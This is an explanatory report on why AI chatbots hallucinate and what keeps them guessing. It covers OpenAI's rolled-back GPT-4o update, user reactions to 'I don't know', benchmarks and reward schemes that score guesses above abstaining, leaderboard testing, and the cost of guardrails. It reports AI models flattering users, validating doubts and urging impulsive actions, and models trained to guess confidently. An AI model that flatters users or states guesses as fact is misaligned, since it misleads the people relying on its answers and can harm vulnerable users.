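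The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI wrote that the update had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", which raised concerns about users' mental health. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, admitted the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

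The episode is evidence for both sides of the argument about incentives. User approval helped cause the fault, first through the ratings and then through the A/B test, but user complaints helped end it. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it watched that weekend, and in its first account it thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". It withdrew the update only four days after launch.

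The contradiction may arise because people enjoy flattery in a single answer but notice it over many. People could also post examples that anyone would recognise as absurd. A model that gave thousands of people slightly wrong dates would be much less likely to cause an outcry, because each person would see only one date and few would know it was wrong. Neither account mentions a fall in use or subscriptions, so OpenAI may have acted to protect its reputation or its users rather than to stop losing customers.

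Before the episode, OpenAI had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to decide whether to launch a model. It has since committed to treating hallucination, deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI says ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both could be right if a company used bad ratings to find answers worth investigating but didn't reward the model for good ones.

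OpenAI still faced pressure to please users after it made ChatGPT safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the company's response for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. According to an extract in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the head of ChatGPT told all employees in October 2025 that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange", with goals that included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, by varunprajan, quotes Hill's summary that safety came with a trade-off of "less usage". This is the most direct evidence that people use a chatbot less when it is less agreeable, but it concerns the chatbot's manner and its effect on vulnerable people, and factual accuracy could have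 a different effect.

### Would people leave a chatbot that says "I don't know"?

Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that users accustomed to confident answers would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it declined even 30% of queries. Xing was responding to a proposal by Kalai and colleagues that tests should stop rewarding guesses. As an example, Xing cited an air-quality project whose users engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings.

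Altman had said something similar two years earlier, though the remark has a narrower meaning in context. In September 2023, the chief executive of Salesforce, a business software company, asked him about the hallucination problem at a Salesforce conference. According to the transcript in Ask More of AI's *The Future of Trusted AI with Marc Benioff and Sam Altman*, Altman replied that much of these systems' value is related to their hallucinating, because they can also come up with new ideas. OpenAI was working on models that would be creative or factual as the user wished. A developer could instead tell a model never to say anything it wasn't 100% sure about, but Altman said that this "naive way" would lose "the magic that people like so much".

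The edited version in Salesforce's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* leaves out that OpenAI was working on the problem. Altman was rejecting a rule that a model should answer only when it is completely certain, which would let it answer hardly anything. His remark is little evidence of whether people would use a different product, a model that declines only when its guess would probably be wrong.

The experiment by Nahar and colleagues tests Xing's prediction more directly. Some participants had 11% of their questions refused, others had 22%, and one group had none. Participants then rated the chatbot overall on 13 items, including whether they intended to use it in future. Those who had seen refusals disliked them, but did not rate the chatbot significantly lower than the group that had seen none. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the refusing chatbots about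 0.4 points lower out of 5.

So a company that looked only at ratings of single answers would overestimate the damage from refusals. But the typical session lasted about 17 minutes, and participants couldn't easily switch to a rival chatbot. Refusing also didn't lead participants to consider the chatbot's other answers more accurate than those of a chatbot that never refused.

Abstention can make some people more receptive to an AI's later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with advice from an AI. One group learned that the AI would advise only when it judged that its advice would help, and it withheld advice on two of the decisions. The other group always got advice. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how many people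 in each switched to the AI's recommendation.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves expert (about a quarter) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The drop among non-experts could easily be chance. The AI abstained at random, and all its advice was sound, so the experts weren't responding to better advice. They seem to have found the AI less tiring when it didn't comment on everything. This suggests that abstention could help sell AI to professionals, though people who take advice won't necessarily pay for it.

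*Learning from AVA* (2026) reports that users of a deployed AI assistant for development research had mixed reactions when it said "I don't know." One user said this was a very useful answer. Another said that if it kept happening, "I'm just going to go and use Google."

Later models that abstain more provide another, looser test. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon declined or only partly answered between a third and a half of the hard questions in AA-Omniscience. This is above Xing's 30%, but consumers also ask easier questions. If one in five of a consumer's questions were that hard, and the model declined 40% of those and none of the others, it would decline 8% overall. That is less than the lower refusal rate in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. Xing's scenario therefore seems to require a model much more cautious than necessary.

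ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o episode, according to OpenAI, and has more than 1.2 billion now. In between, OpenAI released models that declined to answer short factual questions far more often than their predecessors, and users did not leave in large numbers. But GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered nearly every question on AA-Omniscience, whether correctly or not. ChatGPT's growth therefore doesn't show that people accept a chatbot that abstains, and a sceptic could say that OpenAI went back to guessing because users prefer it. A much better test would randomly assign users to versions of one model that abstain at different rates, then count how many in each group still use it three months later.

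Even if refusals drive few people away, a company may still profit from guessing. Suppose a model's guess on a hard question would be wrong 60% of the time, and users notice one wrong answer in five. Only 12% of guesses would then produce a noticed error. Refusing to answer would bring in more future visits than guessing only if each noticed error lost the company more than eight times as many visits as each refusal, even before counting the goodwill from correct guesses. Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2, said in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) that chatbots could show how confident they are, but their makers have no real incentive to do it because "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption."

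### Does advertising make it worse?

A subscriber pays the same fee for ten questions as for a hundred, but the company pays for the computing time each question uses. If a wrong answer makes a subscriber ask again, the company loses a little money. A company that sells advertising may gain instead. Suppose a question costs one cent to answer and brings in three cents from an ad (both figures are invented). A repeated question then costs the subscription business one cent and earns the advertising business two. Advertising also makes each return visit more valuable, which increases the reward for being agreeable.

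Advertising may also give OpenAI some reasons to make ChatGPT accurate. Advertisers mostly bid by the click or by outcome, so a long conversation that leads to no purchase may earn nothing. Free users can also leave without cancelling anything, which should make the company careful about errors they notice. For shopping questions, an advertising business has good reason to understand what the user needs, but less reason to tell someone that the tent they already own is good enough. That incentive to encourage purchases is why OpenAI needs its promise to keep ads from influencing answers.

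Companies also pursued engagement before they had ads to sell. OpenAI set its target for daily users in October 2025, four months before it began testing ads in ChatGPT. Free users are potential subscribers, and investors look at growth, so subscription businesses also have reason to keep people coming back. Google cut its hallucination rate while earning most of its revenue from advertising. Advertising probably weakens the incentive to be accurate on questions where users rarely discover mistakes, but it adds to a pressure that already existed. Comparing error rates on the same questions between ChatGPT's ad-funded and ad-free plans would help to show whether advertising affects the answers.

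## Do benchmarks and training reward models for guessing?

Like users, most benchmarks reward a model for guessing, because they give a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know". Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model and to promote the one they release.

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues, three at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, argued that this scoring helps explain why hallucinations persist. They argued that pretraining makes some false statements hard to avoid, and that the usual tests then discourage developers from removing them. In April 2026, Nature published a revised version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which added an experiment on four commercial models.

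### Why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A researcher can use any language model for the second task, because the model assigns a probability to every statement it might write. The researcher counts a statement as valid if its probability is above some threshold and as false otherwise. If this test is often wrong, the model must also often write false statements.

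The judging test consists half of valid statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half of false ones picked at random. If |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible but false ones, the threshold is 1/|E| and the bound is:

err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_judge is the share of test statements it misjudges. The model's rate of false statements is therefore at least twice its rate of misjudgments, minus two corrections. One correction, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The other, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could predict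 text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

To see how the formula works, suppose a model has to complete a sentence with the birthday of someone whose date of birth is not in its training data. One date is valid and the other 364 are false. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so the model's error rate on the test is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the 99.7% chance that a date picked at random is wrong.

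A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors. It would also imitate real text very badly, so δ would be close to 1 and the formula would guarantee nothing. The bound therefore applies to models that imitate text well, which is the aim of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training.

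### Facts that appear only once

How often a base model hallucinates about birthdays depends on how many of them are missing from its training data. The researchers estimate this with a method of Alan Turing's. If the training data contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of further mentions will probably concern people whose birthdays aren't in the data. The model has no information about those birthdays, so it should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

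The full theorem subtracts corrections for chance. For a perfectly calibrated model, these lower the bound from 20% to about 19% if the training data contain a billion examples, and to about 8% if the data contain a million. The researchers also prove that a calibrated model can achieve a rate of roughly 20%, so with enough data the bound is close to the lowest rate such a model can achieve.

The bound is zero for capitals of countries, which training data mention repeatedly, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles fit this pattern less well, since models have often invented them even though real references tend to appear many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

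Other errors come from the way a model processes text. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 output two or three, probably because it processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled out the word and counted one. A developer can fix errors like this with a better model. But reasoning can't recover a birthday that was never in the training data, so the developer has to add a search tool or train the model to abstain.

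*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as anything the source documents could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it wrote a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper instead separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, so real base models should do worse than the bound.

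### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it would otherwise make something up. But a test that grades answers only as right or wrong gives "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer, so any guess with a chance of being right scores higher on average. If a model guesses on 1,000 questions with a 10% chance of being right on each, it can expect to gain about 100 points and make about 900 false statements without penalty.

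The same calculation can apply to training. Developers often have a model attempt problems with known answers and reward it for getting them right. If a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero, the training favours guessing.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. An answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair answer with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so bluffing may still score better than abstaining.

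OpenAI's comparison of two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA shows that accuracy can be misleading. The older o4-mini narrowly beat gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would have reversed their order.

Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison and added an instruction to guess when unsure. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini had scored lower than o4-mini only because it declined so many questions.

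### Making wrong answers cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention earns zero. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns it an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering scores better than abstaining only when *p* is greater than *t*.

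If *t* is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5/0.5, or 1 point. If *t* is 0.75, it is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The 2025 paper misprints the 3 as 2. The table gives the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | 10% confident | 60% confident | 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
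| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

AA-Omniscience's net score sets *t* at 0.5, since it subtracts one point for a wrong answer and nothing for declining. It still rewards a model for answering when it is 51% sure. Many users would want a much higher threshold. In the earlier checking example, a right answer was worth $10 and an unchecked wrong one cost $500. The matching penalty for a wrong answer is 50 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 98% sure.

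Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Some of India's national entrance exams use them, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues also suggest that benchmarks state the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would. They recommend adding the penalties to popular benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the prominent tests still reward guessing.

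Kalai and colleagues then tested how scoring affects the case for a simple hallucination fix, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. They ran this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models current in early 2026. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right without the fix | Right with it | Wrong without the fix | Wrong with it |
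|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With the fix, GPT-5 gave about 30 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 7 fewer right ones. Most people would consider that a better product, but it would score lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, GPT-5's score rises from 5 to 28 out of 100.

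When the questions stated the scoring rule, the fix improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the researchers used a different version, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. Both versions run the model three times per question, which the comparison doesn't account for. A developer might reject the fix because of the computing bill, regardless of what leaderboards reward.

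### What a developer loses by abstaining alone

Suppose two rival models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and would get 4 of the other 40 right by guessing. If both guess, they tie at 64 points, with 36 wrong answers each. If one developer trains its model to abstain, that model scores 60 and drops to second place. If both developers did this, their models would tie again with no wrong answers, but neither developer has a reason to go first. Under the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, a model that guesses gets 28 and one that abstains gets 60, so the first developer to switch would take the lead.

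Losing rank matters if it hurts the company. Journalists report which models rank highest, and customers who can't run their own tests may use rankings to decide which models to try. Rankings also affect what a developer's staff work on. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, including when they choose data and algorithms. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and several OpenAI launches featured right-or-wrong benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues list. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, which they cite, noted that hallucination benchmarks had "struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

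It is less clear how much revenue depends on rank. In the OpenRouter data that Fradkin studied, many developers kept using Claude even though Gemini had overtaken it on a programming benchmark and charged less. A company with customers like these could lose a few points of accuracy and still keep many of them. A low rank would hurt a new company more, because a high rank may be its best way to attract its first customers.

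### Competing for votes

The clearest evidence of how hard companies work on rankings comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena that doesn't score accuracy. People type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model before a public release. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, and Google had 10 private versions active in early 2025.

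Private testing can inflate a score even when the versions tested are equally good. Each score depends partly on luck, so the highest of several is probably a lucky one. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

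LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but picking the best score inflates the result because scores vary by chance within those margins. If the margins, about 20 points either way, are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

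The two sides disagree more about the usual size of this effect. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place, and at about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena replies that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. On the usual scale for such scores, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and an 11-point lead means winning about 52%.

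The operators also deny favouring large companies, saying any provider may test as many versions as their capacity allows. They promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and LMArena was defending its own product.

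A company that tests 27 different versions learns which one voters like best, and that version may keep its lead even after new votes come in. This may matter more for reliability than the effect that new votes remove. The Decoder quotes the operators as saying that if testing "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". It is a benefit when voters prefer correct answers, but voters often can't tell whether an answer is correct, and people in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Choosing a model by votes could therefore favour confident guessing, just as choosing it by accuracy does. Neither side measured whether the versions that voters preferred made more errors.

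### Benchmarks that penalise false statements

Some scoring has changed since Kalai and colleagues first made their argument. Artificial Analysis now counts AA-Omniscience towards its overall ranking. It has also changed the scoring of a legal benchmark it runs with Harvey, which sells AI to law firms.

The benchmark gives AI agents 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. In an example from Harvey, an agent gets a folder of files about the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company and must analyse how the company's contracts deal with a change of ownership. Three judges grade the work against a list of criteria. In version 1.1, they also check it against the source documents, and work that meets every criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

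Customers' preferences contributed to this change. Harvey's studies found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which outputs lawyers preferred, according to Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. This is how a market incentive should work, with Harvey learning what its customers cared about and helping to build a test that pushes its suppliers to provide it.

The new rule discourages some kinds of guessing more than others. An agent that adds an invented case to an otherwise complete memo now risks losing all credit, so it should leave the case out. But guessing may still be the better strategy when the memo must state a notice period that the agent can't find. In the original version, Artificial Analysis counted a task as a success only if it met every criterion. If that still holds, a memo that omits the period scores zero, the same as one with a wrong guess, while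 a correct guess could still earn credit. To remove this incentive to guess, the benchmark would have to give some credit for clearly stating that the information is missing, or score false statements below zero.

A model may also have seen the test questions before, a separate problem that Google DeepMind is working on. On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a way to test a private model on private questions. Previously, either the evaluator had to send its questions to the developer or the developer had to hand over its model. In the pilot, the model and the questions went into a sealed computing environment on Google's cloud, where the evaluators couldn't see the model's parameters and Google couldn't see the questions or answers.

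OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the tested model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Secret questions make it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers and present the resulting score as general accuracy. They don't reduce the benefit of guessing, because a secret test can still give zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention.

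### What developers report at launch

Developers now publish some scores that penalise wrong answers, but not consistently. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 listed errors and abstentions on SimpleQA alongside accuracy, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, used a net score. When Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it reported SimpleQA accuracy, although Kalai and colleagues say the test's creators never meant accuracy to be the headline figure. Reporting a net score in a system card is a weaker commitment than putting it in the launch announcement, because far fewer customers will read the card.

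OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two days after its researchers' paper appeared in Nature, as the website Live in the Future pointed out. The model set a record for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but rarely declined a question it couldn't answer. The paper's main point is that developers can avoid such a result by rewarding abstention, although the website takes it to mean that the result was "structurally inevitable". Google's later models decline far more often, which shows that developers can avoid it. OpenAI could have known why its model guessed so often and still decided that a more cautious one would sell less well.

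### Is scoring the main cause?

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in OpenAI's own explainer that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Benchmarks influence a model through its developer's choices, and a developer can penalise wrong answers in training whatever the public tests reward. OpenAI also has an interest in blaming hallucinations partly on other people's tests.

Some critics put more weight on users. Wei Xing predicted that people would abandon a chatbot that often declined to answer. If so, a company would have reason to encourage guessing even if every benchmark penalised it. The GPT-4o episode supports this view, since the model became more sycophantic when OpenAI trained it partly on users' ratings. Shao calls hallucinations structurally inevitable and puts more weight on how the models work. If either critic is right, better scoring would help less than Kalai and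 colleagues hope.

The experiment on four models can support either side. Even when the questions stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the fix, so they would have done better by declining every question. Perhaps training on right-or-wrong tests had given them a habit of guessing that one line of instructions couldn't undo. Or perhaps they couldn't distinguish their doubtful answers from the rest, in which case a new scoring rule would reveal the problem but not solve it.

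An older result from GPT-4 suggests that post-training is at least part of the problem. On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after post-training. But post-training includes both human ratings and problems with known answers, and the result doesn't show which of them caused the decline. Kalai and colleagues didn't train any models. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with different penalties for wrong answers and compare how often they hallucinate.

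They also acknowledge that their remedy is limited because users rarely state how confident a model should be before it answers. A model could learn to abstain perfectly when a question includes a penalty for wrong answers and still guess in ordinary conversations, where nobody mentions one. The developer would still have to decide how cautious the model should be when asked about a film and when asked about a drug dose.

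## Who pays for accuracy work and guardrails, and what gets priority?

Once a developer has decided how cautious its model should be, somebody has to pay to make it that cautious. Some of the cost arises once per model, some with every answer, and some after the answer has reached a reader.

| Work | Who pays | When the cost arises |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, post-training and testing | Provider | Once per model |
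| Reasoning, web search and repeated sampling | Provider on free and flat-fee plans, customer under per-token pricing | With every answer |
| Grounding, guardrails and monitoring | Deployer | At set-up, then with every answer |
| Reading and correcting | Staff or end users | With every answer they check |

If an error can be removed during training, that is the cheapest place to remove it, because the cost is spread over every answer the model writes. If a provider spends $10 million on better training data and its model writes 100 billion answers, the data adds a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each. An employee paid $40 an hour who spends three minutes checking one answer adds $2. The provider may still underinvest, because it keeps only part of the benefit.

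Companies that deploy a model can have a lot of accuracy work to do themselves, as the accounting and consulting firm EY shows. In *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues worry about invented regulations and wrong figures in audit reports and tax advice. Some of them run a team that assesses risks and reviews other companies' models. The paper recommends narrowing each question to a jurisdiction and period, retrieving documents from an authoritative collection, removing outdated versions, and then checking the answer and blocking any claim without a source. It also recommends human review, but notes that this doesn't scale to a whole enterprise. EY would pay for all of these measures on top of the model.

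### Three ways to catch an error

In a grounding check, a program splits an answer into separate claims, and a second model judges whether any passage in the documents retrieved for that answer supports each one. The deployer can then delete an unsupported claim, block the whole answer, or make the first model search again and rewrite it. The check fails if the search found the wrong document or an old version of the right one, since a claim that matches a repealed tax rule can still pass. It also flags true statements that the documents don't mention.

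The automated judge in HalluHard worked in much the same way and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. But that figure combines missed errors with false alarms, and a deployer needs to know the rate of each because they have different consequences.

A consistency check needs no documents. The system asks the model the same question several times and compares the answers. If they agree, the user gets one of them. Otherwise, the system declines to answer or passes the question to a person. Dates and names are easy to compare, but for longer answers another model has to judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing.

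The experiment by Kalai and colleagues, in which four models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed, gives both kinds of error rate. These percentages are calculated from the rounded results in the previous section:

| Model | Wrong answers removed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 8% |

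The check helped Claude Opus 4.5 least, probably because that model already declined about a third of the questions without it. Its remaining wrong answers were presumably ones it gave with fairly high confidence, and a model tends to repeat such answers. The main weakness of consistency checks is that they catch errors that vary from one attempt to the next but miss false facts the model has learned thoroughly. SimpleQA is a hard test, so the check would probably reject fewer right answers to everyday questions.

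The third kind of guardrail checks statements about a policy against formal rules. In the example of the customer who wants to return a coat after 45 days, somebody first has to write the shop's policy as a rule: a refund is allowed only if 30 days or fewer have passed since purchase. When the chatbot drafts a reply, a model extracts the facts and the conclusion from the conversation (45 days, refund allowed). A program then applies the rule and reports whether the conclusion contradicts it, follows from it, or can't be settled with the facts given.

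Because the program applies the rule mechanically, this check can be more dependable than having a second model judge the reply. Its errors come from the translation into rules and facts. If the shop accepts faulty coats for a year and nobody wrote that exception down, the check will block a correct reply. If the customer wrote "I got it in March" and the model extracts the wrong number of days, the program will apply the rule correctly to a false fact. The check also can't help with a question the rules don't cover, such as whether the coat is warm enough for Norway. A buyer should therefore ask how often the whole process gives the right verdict, because a figure for the logical step alone would be close to 100% and leave out the translation errors.

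### What it costs to catch four errors in five

Suppose an answer costs one cent to generate and 5% of answers are wrong. A deployer decides to sample five answers to every question, which multiplies the generation cost about fivefold. Suppose also that comparing the samples misses 20% of the errors and that staff correct the rest. The error rate then falls from 5% to 1%. (This is optimistic, since two samples removed at most 68% of wrong answers in the SimpleQA experiment.)

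For every 1,000 answers, the deployer pays an extra $40 for computing and catches 40 errors, or $1 per error caught. If the price of computing changes, catching an error still costs 100 times as much as generating one answer. If computing were the only cost, almost every business should do this.

But the check will also flag some correct answers. If it flags 10% of them, there will be 95 false alarms per 1,000 answers, so staff will have to review 135 answers to find the 40 errors. At $2 each, the reviews cost $270, nearly seven times as much as the extra computing, and bring the total cost per error caught to $7.75. That is well worth paying for an insurer whose chatbot might promise cover that doesn't exist, but not for a service that recommends films.

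The deployer could avoid the reviews by automatically blocking every flagged answer. Then 95 customers who would have received a correct answer would get none, and the deployer would have to decide how much that matters.

The same guardrail becomes less cost-effective as the model improves. If only 1% of answers were wrong, the check would catch 8 errors per 1,000 answers and raise 99 false alarms. Each error caught would cost about $32, four times as much as before. A deployer with a good model will usually do better running the check only on questions where a mistake is expensive.

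### Will cheaper computing make checking routine?

By OpenAI's own figures, the cost of reaching a given level of factual accuracy is falling very quickly. *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company tests factuality on anonymised real conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. Luna is the smallest and cheapest of OpenAI's three model sizes, and Sol is the largest. When set to reason for longer, September's GPT-6 Luna matched July's GPT-5.6 Sol on this test at about a hundredth of the cost.

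Cheaper computing should make automatic checks routine where nobody has to handle the results. A program that looks up every citation, or samples five answers and returns the most common one, will soon cost almost nothing for a short question. Cheaper computing makes much less difference where people review what the check flags. In the example above, a tenfold fall in the price of computing would reduce the extra computing cost from $40 to $4, but the staff reviews would still cost $270, so the total would fall by only 12%. To make such a check much cheaper, a developer has to reduce the number of false alarms or the time each one takes to resolve.

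Customers may also prefer to spend the savings on something other than checking. The buyers that Demirer and colleagues studied mostly used falling prices to move to more capable models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertises that "the same usage allowance covers more tasks" than with earlier models, and suggests automating high-volume work such as copying invoice details into accounting software. A business that follows this advice could end up with more errors even if its error rate falls. If the error rate halves and the business automates three times as many invoices, it will have one and a half times as many mistakes to find.

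### How accuracy varies with effort and price

Many current models have a setting, usually called effort, that lets the user or developer choose how much reasoning the model does. Higher effort uses more tokens, takes longer and, under per-token pricing, costs more.

In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-sized model that costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Terra. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.1 Terra, Claims To Be A Faster & Cheaper Model* reported that, at low effort, the new model had an error rate of 16.7% on OpenAI's internal benchmark, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. At maximum effort, the new model's error rate was 4.3%.

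These figures may overstate how often everyday answers are wrong. OpenAI's September factuality test used conversations in which a model had already made a mistake. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) mentions an internal test for Terra that used prompts designed to trick models. If Terra's error rates come from either kind of test, they are much higher than most users would experience.

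Testing on flagged conversations can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but not the same ones. On a test made up only of the first model's mistakes, the first will do terribly and the second will get every question right, even though neither is better overall. The comparison is fair only if the flagged mistakes came from a broad mix of models, or from one that isn't being compared. Such a test also leaves out errors that users never noticed.

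Effort makes less difference on AA-Omniscience, where the model has to recall facts without looking them up. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 at three settings:

| Effort | Correct | Net score | Wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% |

Raising effort from high to maximum adds about two right answers per hundred and removes about one wrong one. Terra's improvement covers a much wider range, from low to maximum, and most of it may come from the first few increases in effort. Reasoning also cannot supply a date that the model never learned.

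Paying for several copies of a model has diminishing returns too. OpenAI's July launch document, *GPT-5.6* (2026), describes an "ultra" setting that normally runs four agents in parallel and uses more tokens. It reduced Sol's failure rate from 9.6% to 7.8% on BrowseComp, a web research test, and from 11.2% to 8.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. These tests measure whether the model completes difficult tasks, not how often it states falsehoods, but they suggest that buying several attempts from one model removes only a minority of its failures.

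### What free users get

None of Terra's figures apply to free ChatGPT users, because OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra only to API customers and to subscribers on plans such as Plus, Pro and Enterprise. In August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users and for Go, the $8 plan, with unlimited text chat. Free users who want the model to spend longer on a question have to press a "Think" button, according to *GPT-5.6免费了？* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 智东西. Plus and Pro users got the larger Sol model and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a slider to set how much effort ChatGPT puts into each response. In October OpenAI began replacing both models with their GPT-6 versions, still giving Luna to free users and Sol to most paying ones.

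The difference in accuracy between the free and paid models seems to be small. OpenAI tested the August models on financial, medical and legal questions and counted the responses with at least one factual error. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced, such responses were about 62% less common with Luna, the free model, and 68% less common with Sol, the paid one. For every 100 faulty responses from the old model, Luna would give about 38 and Sol 32, so Luna made about a fifth more than Sol. These figures are relative, so they don't show how often any of the models made errors.

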